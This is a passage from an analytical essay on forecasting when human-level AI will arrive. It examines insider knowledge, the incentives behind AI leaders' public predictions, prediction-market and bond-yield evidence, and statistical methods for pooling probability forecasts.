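Dividing by 14 assumes that progress will continue at the same pace, and a hidden result might show that it won't. The pace has changed before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

A forecaster in April 2024 might have thought some milestone required another 60 points. At 8 points a year, reaching it would take seven and a half years, but at 15 it would take only four. An OpenAI employee who saw an early reasoning model and correctly guessed what it meant for the trend could have shortened their forecast by three and a half years, despite having the information only a few months before outsiders.

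The effect is larger for people who expect the milestone to take longer. In this table, three forecasters learn of a hidden model that is 7 points ahead. The last two columns show what happens if they also learn something about the pace of progress.

| Years to milestone, from public information | With the 7-point lead only | If the pace has also doubled | If each further 14 points also takes 10% less time than the last |
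|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 29.5 | 14.8 | 9.6 |

The lead brings every date forward by six months. Evidence that research is speeding itself up, as in the last column, shortens the longest forecast by about twenty years. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly suggests that during an intelligence explosion, a two-month lead might give people who work at AI companies a much larger knowledge advantage than it does now.

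Private information could explain a gap of decades between forecasts, but only if it is about the pace of progress. A single impressive model is weak evidence about pace, because it may reflect a one-time jump. Results from a series of internal models, or a direct measurement of how fast research is going, would be much stronger evidence.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress is public evidence of this kind. Anyone who has read it and still expects AI to take decades already has this information, so they must doubt the figure or doubt that the pace will last.

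### Comparing insiders with other experts

If secret information affected forecasts across the industry, people who work in it should give different answers from other experts. Murphy and colleagues divided LEAP's experts into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance if the groups had identical views.

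This is good evidence against a secret that the whole industry shares, but much weaker evidence against one known only to the few people with access to the strongest models. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip designer. If all 20 had seen something that moved their forecasts by one standard deviation, the industry average would move by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison with another group of 76 would detect a shift of that size only slightly more than a third of the time.

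Staff at leading labs were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who responded. Giving their answers more weight raised their share to 16%, but it couldn't add what the people who didn't respond knew. The surveys also took place in 2025, before the breakthroughs that Mills describes.

Company leaders presumably have the most access, and their dates are much earlier. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The table shows some of the statements they collected and later ones by two founders of Google DeepMind. The later statements come from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

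| Leader | Date of statement | What the leader expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | Increasingly likely by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI | 2030–2035, possibly near the early end |
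| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's 2025 forecast was later than the range in Murphy and colleagues' summary, but his forecast has since moved into that range. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis had said earlier in 2026 that AGI was three to five years away, though news outlets disagree about his previous figures. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

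Legg's minimal AGI is an easier target, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. He would consider it achieved if a system passed tests on a broad set of these tasks and teams of people then spent months looking for weak points without finding any. "Full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. The Decoder reports that he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

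In September 2026 the two men helped launch a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their launch essay said today's systems still failed at some basic tasks and predicted that these gaps would close soon. Legg said at the time that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

What Hassabis calls AGI sounds much like Legg's full AGI, which would come in the early 2030s on Legg's figures. So two founders of the same lab gave dates a few years apart for similar milestones. Erdil, who also works there, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Some of the difference comes from definitions, and Legg spoke ten months before Hassabis. Erdil may also have seen less inside information than they have. Still, people at one company can disagree by about a decade, so working there doesn't settle when these milestones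 will arrive.

Legg's forecast is also much older than any of the models. According to Frontier Voices, an online archive of statements by AI leaders, it was in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that he first gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. The company's private results can't have been the source of that date, though they may have given him reasons to keep it.

Other experts had heard the leaders' predictions and discounted them. One LEAP panelist called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud", and another recalled Musk's promises about self-driving cars. The experts may have discounted these predictions too much, since Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

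### Why a forecast may not be a belief

Leaders may have reasons to announce a date they don't believe. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out how far a forecaster would depart from an honest answer in order to seem well informed or to win a contest.

As in the signal model, let h be the precision of public information and s the precision of a forecaster's private clue. The weight that the forecaster gives the clue is then:

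**Honest forecast: w = s/(h + s)**

**Forecast for reputation: w²**

**Forecast for a contest: the value of c that solves h × c² = s × (1 − c)**

Suppose public information points to HLMI in 2040, the clue points to 2030, and the public information is four times as precise.

| Motive | Weight on the private clue | Years earlier than 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 2.0 |
| Reputation | 4% | 0.4 |
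| Winning a contest | 39% | 3.9 |

A forecaster who cares about reputation worries about what the forecast reveals. If the audience expects honesty, it will infer from a forecast of 2038 that the forecaster's clue pointed to 2030. But the forecaster thinks 2038 is the most likely year, and if HLMI arrives then, a clue pointing to 2030 will look poor. The forecaster would rather seem to have had a clue pointing to 2038, and so announces a date only five months before 2040.

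Contests instead give forecasters a reason to move away from the public estimate. Most entrants stay near it, so anyone who wins there shares the prize with many others. A forecast further out is a little less accurate but has far fewer rivals.

The contest weight of 39% is almost the same as the 40% in the earlier example, where the panelists trusted their clues too much. Anyone who saw only the central forecasts couldn't tell whether the panelists were overconfident or had judged their clues correctly and were trying to stand out.

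An audience that understands the reputational motive won't take forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then can't convey everything they know, and may convey only something as rough as "early" or "late". They add that forecasters who know they are talented have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people's forecasts tend to differ more from the public estimate.

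Both versions assume that forecasters don't care what people do with their forecasts and can't affect the outcome. Neither is true of someone who runs an AI company. Forecasting an early date may attract investors and staff, and the person running the company helps decide how fast it trains new models. But commercial motives don't always favor early dates, because saying that dangerous AI is close can invite regulation. After making early forecasts himself, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

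Stock analysts provide better evidence about incentives, because thousands of their forecasts can be checked against results every quarter. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied about 1.4 million forecasts of company earnings from 1985 to 2001. They compared each forecast's error with its distance from the consensus, the average of earlier forecasts.

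Analysts gave good news far too much weight and bad news slightly too little. If they had weighted their private information correctly, the distance between a forecast and the consensus wouldn't predict the forecast's error. But when forecasts were above the consensus, each extra cent of distance went with about 0.75 cents more overestimation. Forecasts below the consensus also tended to be too high, by about 0.14 cents for each cent of distance.

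Overconfidence could also explain some of this pattern, so Chen and Jiang checked whether it varied with what analysts stood to gain. Analysts leaned further toward good news when their employers later helped the company sell shares or bonds. They exaggerated private information more when they covered heavily traded stocks, which can bring more commissions, and less just before earnings came out, when people would remember a mistake. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives mattered more than psychological bias, though they could measure incentives only indirectly.

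There is no good reason to think the 0.75 figure holds for AI leaders, and their recent record suggests that it would discount their forecasts too heavily. If the consensus for some milestone were 2040 and a company leader said 2028, applying that figure would make the best guess 2037.

### Telling knowledge from incentive

An employee could forecast an early date because of private knowledge, an incentive, or, as with Legg, an outlook held before taking the job. These explanations lead to different predictions.

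| What researchers could observe | If the cause is private knowledge | If the cause is an incentive to name an early date | If the cause is an earlier outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's forecasts from before joining | Similar to outsiders' | Similar to outsiders' | Already early |
| Anonymous answers, with prizes for accuracy | Still early | Later than public statements | Still early |
| The company publishes what the employee knew | Outsiders move toward the employee | The gap stays | The gap stays |
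| The employee leaves and sells any shares | Little change at first | The date moves later at once | Little change |

None of these tests is perfect. LEAP already rewards accuracy, but anonymity may not make people candid. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of an anonymous survey of economists, which found that the economists faced much the same incentives as in surveys that print their names. This may be because professionals give surveys the same forecasts they sell to clients. Publication is also a difficult test, because a company's employees have usually seen its next model by the time it releases the current one.

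Short-run questions on a range of subjects would avoid some of these problems. An Anthropic employee with private knowledge should beat outsiders on questions about Anthropic's next model, but not on questions about self-driving taxis or drug approvals. Someone who is simply optimistic about technology will tend to give early dates for all of them. With enough results, researchers could repeat Chen and Jiang's test to see whether insiders' errors grow with their distance from the consensus. Trades based on inside knowledge could provide further evidence, since they put the insider's own money at risk.

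## What market prices reveal

Market prices are an obvious place to look for private information about AI timelines because traders can make money by acting on what they believe, whereas surveys rely on people to answer honestly. Suppose an employee at an AI company knows that a new model will come out this month, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 40 cents. If the employee keeps buying until the price reaches 90 cents, anyone who looks at the price can guess roughly what the employee knows.

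### Why anyone takes the other side

The employee needs somebody to sell at 40 cents, but a careful seller would wonder why a stranger is so keen to buy. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this suspicion can stop trade completely. Their proof assumes that people dislike risk, agree about how to interpret new evidence, and have already made every trade that suited their needs and prior beliefs. If some of them then receive private evidence, it can't be common knowledge that they all want to trade again.

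An example adapted from theirs shows why. A and B consider an even bet of one dollar on whether HLMI will arrive by 2035, with A betting that it will. They agree on these probabilities:

| Scenario | Scenario holds and HLMI arrives by 2035 | Scenario holds and HLMI doesn't arrive by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

A's evidence shows which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the true scenario. B's evidence does the same for {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The true scenario is 3, so A knows only that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of HLMI by 2035 at two in three. B knows only that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one in three, so both find the bet attractive.

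But A should consider when B would accept. B would refuse in scenario 4 or 5, because of those two, A would accept only in 4, where HLMI is likely and B would probably lose. So if B accepts, A can infer that the true scenario is 3, where the chance is even and A has nothing to gain. B can work this out too, and if either of them is even slightly averse to risk, they won't bet.

People do bet on AI, so some of these conditions must fail. Different priors are enough to start betting, but once A and B have bet on that difference, new private evidence gives them no reason to bet again. Continued trade needs another cause, such as a new wish for insurance or disagreement about what the latest evidence means. Some people also bet for fun, or wrongly think they know more than everyone else. An insider makes money from traders like these, but a busy market in AI contracts isn't by itself a sign that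 anyone has private information.

Prices can also reveal information without any trade, if everyone adjusts the price at which they would buy or sell. Milgrom and Stokey show that, under their assumptions, the change in relative prices depends only on the new information, whereas the price level also depends on traders' wealth, tastes and prior beliefs.

### From a price to an average belief

People often read a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that this can be badly wrong, even as a summary of what the traders think. He assumed that traders care only about their expected winnings, bet their whole budgets, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Then:

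**Price = share of traders whose probability is above the price**

If p is the price, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At 25 cents, the range is about 6% to 44%.

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and 25 of them think the contract is worth more than 25 cents. The 25 optimists spend $2,500 on "yes" at 25 cents, which buys 10,000 contracts. The other 75 spend $7,500 on "no" at 75 cents, which also buys 10,000, so the market balances. It balances however strongly they hold their views:

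| | Strong optimists | Mild optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given by the 25 optimists | 90% | 30% |
| Probability given by the other 75 | 20% | 2% |
| Average belief | 37.5% | 9% |
| Price if everyone bets everything | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Price if people bet more when they see a bigger advantage | 37.5 cents | 9 cents |

The last row comes from a reply by Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They thought it unrealistic that someone would stake everything on an advantage of one cent. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys this many contracts:

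**Contracts bought = y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))**

A negative number means betting on "no". Purchases and sales balance only when the price, p, equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different views. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with other ordinary attitudes to risk, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average when beliefs spanned ten points.

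Beliefs about AI cover a much wider range. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that their approximation may fail when beliefs vary widely, especially if they form two clusters, as answers about full automation did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

On either account, a price doesn't show how much traders disagree. A contract can cost 25 cents because everyone thinks the chance is about 25%, or because a quarter of traders are nearly certain of "yes" and the rest are nearly certain of "no". Manski suggests it may be better to ask people for their probabilities directly and reward accuracy.

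### Contracts on AGI

Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading, so a forecaster there doesn't need anyone to take the other side. Accurate traders can still gain influence as they win play money, but an employee has little reason to risk a job by using a company secret to win it.

The real-money contracts on AGI depend on what OpenAI announces. Polymarket's pays out if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the end of 2026. The Kalshi rule in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires that "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and other Kalshi contracts have earlier deadlines. The Polymarket price comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and the Kalshi prices in the table come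 from Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*.

| Contract | Date of price | Price of "yes" | Total trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Early June 2026 | 12 cents | $78,000 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 2026 | 29 cents | $810,000 for all deadlines |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 2026 | 46 cents | Included above |

These contracts all depend on OpenAI announcing AGI, so they would pay out if OpenAI used the word early for publicity, but not if Google built AGI first or if OpenAI built it and called it something else. The most valuable private information for a trader would therefore be OpenAI's announcement plans, which may have little to do with when machines will be able to do most jobs. The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. That doesn't conflict with the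 real-money prices, because Manifold's question was about when AGI would arrive, not when OpenAI would announce it.

Few people trade the AGI contracts. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract, which had about $9,000 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against. By comparison, a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June had attracted $1.8 million, and The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model release.

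### Bets that take years to pay

A trader who bets on 2036 has to leave the money there until 2036 or find someone to buy the contract sooner. Suppose the platform pays no interest and the trader could safely earn a return of r a year elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in T years is then worth d today, where d = 1/(1 + r)ᵀ. A trader who puts the chance at q should:

**Buy "yes" only if the price is below q × d**

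**Buy "no" only if the price of "yes" is above 1 − (1 − q) × d**

Between those prices, the trader does better by staying out. This table assumes a return of 5% a year.

| Years to deadline | Prices at which someone who believes 40% stays out | Highest price at which someone certain of "no" stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 to 43 cents | 5 cents |
| 3 | 35 to 48 cents | 14 cents |
| 10 | 25 to 63 cents | 39 cents |
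| 20 | 15 to 77 cents | 62 cents |

Ten years before a market settles, a few enthusiasts could hold the price of an impossible event at 39 cents, because it wouldn't be worth betting against them and forgoing interest on the stake for that long. Paying interest on stakes would remove most of this problem. Traders can also plan to sell early, but then they are betting on what other traders will think in a year or two.

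The money may also be worth more or less if AI has transformed the economy by the time the contract pays. Let m be the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Leaving aside the delay, the price at which a small bet is just worthwhile is:

**Fair price to this trader = q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)**

Two people might both think there is a 50% chance of HLMI by the deadline. One expects to be so rich afterward that an extra dollar will matter only a quarter as much, so m is 0.25 and the contract is worth 20 cents to them. The other expects to lose their job and need the money badly, so m is 4 and the contract is worth 80 cents. Both would be better off trading at 50 cents, even though they agree on the probability of HLMI. For someone who expects HLMI to kill everyone, m is zero and the contract is worthless, however certain they are that HLMI is coming.

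### Trading on company secrets

In June 2026 US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that the employee won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly by using company data. The case involved search data, not an AI model, but regulators and the platforms evidently take insider trading seriously. The same month, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described the platforms' efforts to curb it.

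If the allegation is true, it shows that an employee's private information can be worth a lot in bets on short-run events. There seems to be no comparable case for long-run AI dates, but insiders have little reason to bet on them. Polymarket's AGI contract had only $78,000 of trading in total, so it couldn't have made anyone a million dollars. An employee with strong private evidence that AI would automate most work by 2032 would probably buy shares in AI companies or chipmakers instead, and those share prices depend on much more than timelines. The lack of suspicious bets on distant dates is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has private information about them.

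### What interest rates should do

Government bonds avoid some of these problems. Investors trade them in enormous quantities, and some take 30 years or more to mature. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. In a simple version of the standard theory:

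**r ≈ ρ + x + γ × g**

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later for its own sake, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth instead, the rate would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

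Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't sure of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence that they give it a low probability. Suppose a bond pays $1 in 30 years. If growth stays at 2%, the bond is worth about 41 cents today. If growth jumps to 30% for the last ten of those years, it is worth about 2 cents. Investors who are unsure will pay an average of the two, weighted by probability:

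| Chance investors give the event | Rate if the event is ten years of 30% growth | Rate if the event is extinction before the bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |

A 20% chance of either event raises the rate by only about 0.7 points, because the bond keeps its ordinary value in the other 80% of cases. Changes in government borrowing or in demand for safe assets could easily hide an increase that small.

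Economists also disagree about whether the rate should rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones, and someone who expects AI to produce a cure for aging has a good reason to save for it. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) concludes that rates would rise, assuming that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of its labor. Competition for that wealth could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. A year later, Maresca published another model in which progress in AI can lower the rate on safe bonds.

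### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how interest rates change when news about AI comes out, rather than whether they are high or low. The paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, it tracks yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after.

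Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, the p-value was 0.04 for a window of 15 trading days on each side of each date and 0.13 for the full 30. So the evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and inconclusive for the longer one.

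Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases according to whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 for the two windows. They did not change significantly around the other 13. Removing any single release made little difference, but removing some combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The first version of the study, described in the working paper's abstract, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. In a separate analysis of 2025, yields again tended to fall around releases after which the forecast date moved earlier, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few releases.

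Chow and colleagues' argument predicts a rise, not a fall, after good news about AI. Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release might have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

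Demand for safe bonds could rise even if investors don't think that AI will disappoint. One possible reason is that the gains from AI go mainly to people who are already rich, who save more of their income than others do and put some of it into safe bonds. Another is that the investors who set bond prices may not own much AI stock and may expect AI to reduce their wages, so they would want more safe savings even if the economy as a whole grew faster. Both explanations depend on who holds bonds and what they want protection from.

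Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If investors fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which should have fallen if investors had begun to see the debt as safer.

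Under most of these explanations, yields should also rise when progress disappoints, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "disappointing" releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If that pattern is real, yields may reflect investors' beliefs about who will profit from AI as well as how soon it will arrive. A forecaster who sees yields fall after a release therefore can't tell whether investors' timelines changed, let alone by how many years.

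The study contains a hint of private information. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, and some outsiders had early access to the models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But trading volume in government bonds was not unusual around the releases, and the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the companies, mostly moved as it did around random dates. Even if news of the models leaked to bond investors, it gave them a lead of two or three weeks.

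## Pooling rules and what each assumes about information

A prediction market combines its traders' beliefs into a price, but anyone reading a survey has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose three people share a prior of 10% that HLMI will arrive by 2035. After looking at some evidence, all three say 30%.

If they all saw the same evidence, the combined answer is 30%. If each saw separate evidence, it is about 86%. The steps are easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

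1. The prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and ln(1/9) is −2.20.
2. A forecast of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and ln(3/7) is −0.85.
3. Each person's evidence therefore added 1.35.
4. Evidence that all three share counts once: −2.20 + 1.35 = −0.85, which is 30%.
5. Separate evidence counts three times: −2.20 + 3 × 1.35 = 1.85. That is odds of about 6.4 to 1, and 6.4/7.4 is 86%.

"Separate" here means conditionally independent given the outcome. Once we know whether HLMI arrives by 2035, learning what one person saw doesn't help us predict what the others saw. Employees of three companies who had each tested only their own company's model might come close to meeting this condition, but three readers of METR's chart would not, because they all saw the same data.

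Most groups share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose public news took three people from 10% to 20%, and separate private evidence then took each of them to 30%. The public news should count once and each person's private evidence should count separately, which gives a combined forecast of 56%. The combined forecast would be 30% if all their evidence were shared, and 86% if none of it were. Each person reports 30% in all three cases, so nobody can choose between the combined forecasts without knowing where the individual ones came from.

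### Four ways to combine answers

Let qᵢ be person i's probability and wᵢ that person's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. All the examples here use equal weights. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

**Linear pool = Σ wᵢ × qᵢ**

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order:

**Median = the value with as many answers above it as below it**

The log-odds pool averages the log-odds and turns the result back into a probability:

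**L = Σ wᵢ × ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)), and log-odds pool = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ)**

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from the prior. If L₀ is the log-odds of the prior and k is the extremizing factor, then:

**Extremized log-odds = L₀ + k × (L − L₀)**

A factor of k = 1 leaves the log-odds pool unchanged, which is right when everyone saw the same evidence. When N people have entirely separate evidence, k should be N, which is how the three forecasts of 30% became 86%.

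The rules give different results when people disagree, especially if somebody claims to be certain. In this table the prior is again 10%.

| Rule | Answers of 5%, 30% and 70% | Answers of 0%, 30% and 70% | When the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 35% | 33% | One of several rival views is right, and nobody knows which |
| Median | 30% | 30% | People share their evidence, but some answers are careless |
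| Log-odds pool | 27% | 0% | People share their evidence and make small random errors in log-odds |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with k = 3 | 81% | 0% | Each person has separate evidence and has used it correctly |

Changing one answer from 1% to 0% barely changes a linear pool and doesn't change the median. In a log-odds pool, a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. That is appropriate if the person has a proof, but not if they typed a zero to mean "very unlikely". If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the log-odds pool is undefined.

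Extremizing also requires a good estimate of the prior. Many forecasters use 50% because it is neutral, but people rarely start from 50% when they think about unusual events. Extremizing the three forecasts of 30% away from 50%, with k still at 3, gives 7% instead of 86%. All three people had become more confident that HLMI was coming, but starting from 50% treats their evidence as evidence against it.

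### Why averages are too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a linear pool of different forecasts is miscalibrated even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The pooled probabilities are also too close to the middle.

Suppose A and B forecast 100 events, 50 of which will happen. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and so correctly assigns each event a probability of either 80% or 20%.

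| Forecasts | Number of events | How many happen | Linear pool | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34 | 32 | 80% | 94% |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 32 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| Both say 20% | 34 | 2 | 20% | 6% |

When both tests point the same way, the pooled forecast should be more confident than either person's, but an average can't be higher than the highest forecast. Averaging also fails when only one person has evidence. If B has no test and always says 50%, the pooled forecast is 35% for events that happen 20% of the time and 65% for events that happen 80% of the time.

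Ranjan and Gneiting fix this by passing the linear pool through an adjustable curve, the cumulative beta distribution, which can push probabilities towards 0% and 100%. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, almost exactly the correction needed for A and B. But someone has to fit those parameters to past results, and there are none for HLMI.

Despite this result, plain averages have a good record. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more elaborate methods. One likely reason is that forecasters are often overconfident. Suppose A's and B's tests are right only two times in three, so each should say 67% or 33%, but they trust the tests too much and still say 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, the event happens exactly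 80% of the time. The linear pool is perfectly calibrated in this case because the caution introduced by averaging cancels the individuals' overconfidence.

Linear pooling of whole distributions tends to increase the spread, which Yu, Taylor and Meng describe as one of its main limitations. By the law of total variance, the pool's variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts (W) plus the variance of their means (D). If each person's range is already wide enough, adding D makes the pool too wide. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) used American share returns and daily temperatures in Seattle to test pools that adjust the spread. Both produce a new result every day, so a forecaster soon learns how much to adjust.

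### How an average overcounts public evidence

Averaging estimates of a quantity, such as a test score, has the same flaw. In the signal model, everyone combines a public estimate p, of precision h, with a private clue of precision s. If z̄ is the average of the N clues, the average forecast is:

**(h × p + s × z̄)/(h + s)**

Someone who saw all the clues would instead forecast:

**(h × p + N × s × z̄)/(h + N × s)**

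Averaging N forecasts differs from pooling the forecasters' private clues directly only in how much weight the public estimate gets relative to the clues. Every forecast already includes the public estimate, so the average weights it as if there were only one private clue instead of N.

In the imaginary panel with vague clues, h is 0.01, s is 0.0025 and N is 100. The public estimate of the score is 30%, and the clues average 40%.

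| | Weight on public estimate | Weight on clues | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 forecasts | 80% | 20% | 32.0% |
| Someone who saw all 100 clues | 4% | 96% | 39.6% |

The second forecast is N(h + s)/(h + Ns) times as far from the public estimate as the first forecast, the average, and in the same direction. This factor is 4.8 here, and for a large panel it is close to 1 divided by the private share. The factor is smaller when private clues are better, because people with good clues have already moved most of the way towards them.

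LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts gave an estimated private share of 38%, which implies a factor of about 2.6. But the interval ran from less than 1% to 70%, so the factor could be anything from 1.4 to more than 100. The public estimate is also uncertain, because nobody recorded what the panelists would have predicted from public evidence alone. The median expert predicted a score of 31%. If public evidence alone pointed to 25%, the corrected forecast would be about 41%, very near the actual result, but if it pointed to 35%, the corrected forecast would be about 25%.

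### Partly overlapping evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, worked out how much to extremize when forecasters share some of their evidence. They begin with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. Each should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at two-thirds. If they watched the same flip, the combined answer is also two-thirds, but if they watched different flips, it is four-fifths.

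In their main model, many small pieces of information add up to decide whether an event happens, and each forecaster sees some of the pieces. Let δ be the fraction of all the pieces that each person sees, and λ the fraction of those that any two people have in common. The extremizing factor is then:

**k = γ × √(1 − δ)/√(1 − δγ), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1) × λ)**

The factor applies to probit scores, which are similar to log-odds but use the bell curve to convert probabilities. The prior is 50%. This table shows the combined forecast when ten people all say 60% and each has seen 5% of the information.

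| Overlap between any two people, λ | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 0% | More than 99.9% |

Even a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit of having many forecasters. However large the group, γ can't exceed 1/λ, so if any two people share half of their evidence, a hundred of them justify little more extremizing than two people with separate evidence. (More overlap means less extremizing here because the model starts from the prior, and everyone has already counted the shared evidence in full. The factor of 4.8 above starts from the public estimate, which already includes it.)

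AI forecasters probably have a lot of evidence in common. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and told all respondents that the current figure was 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Because all three groups started from the same number, their similar answers confirm each other less strongly than independent estimates would.

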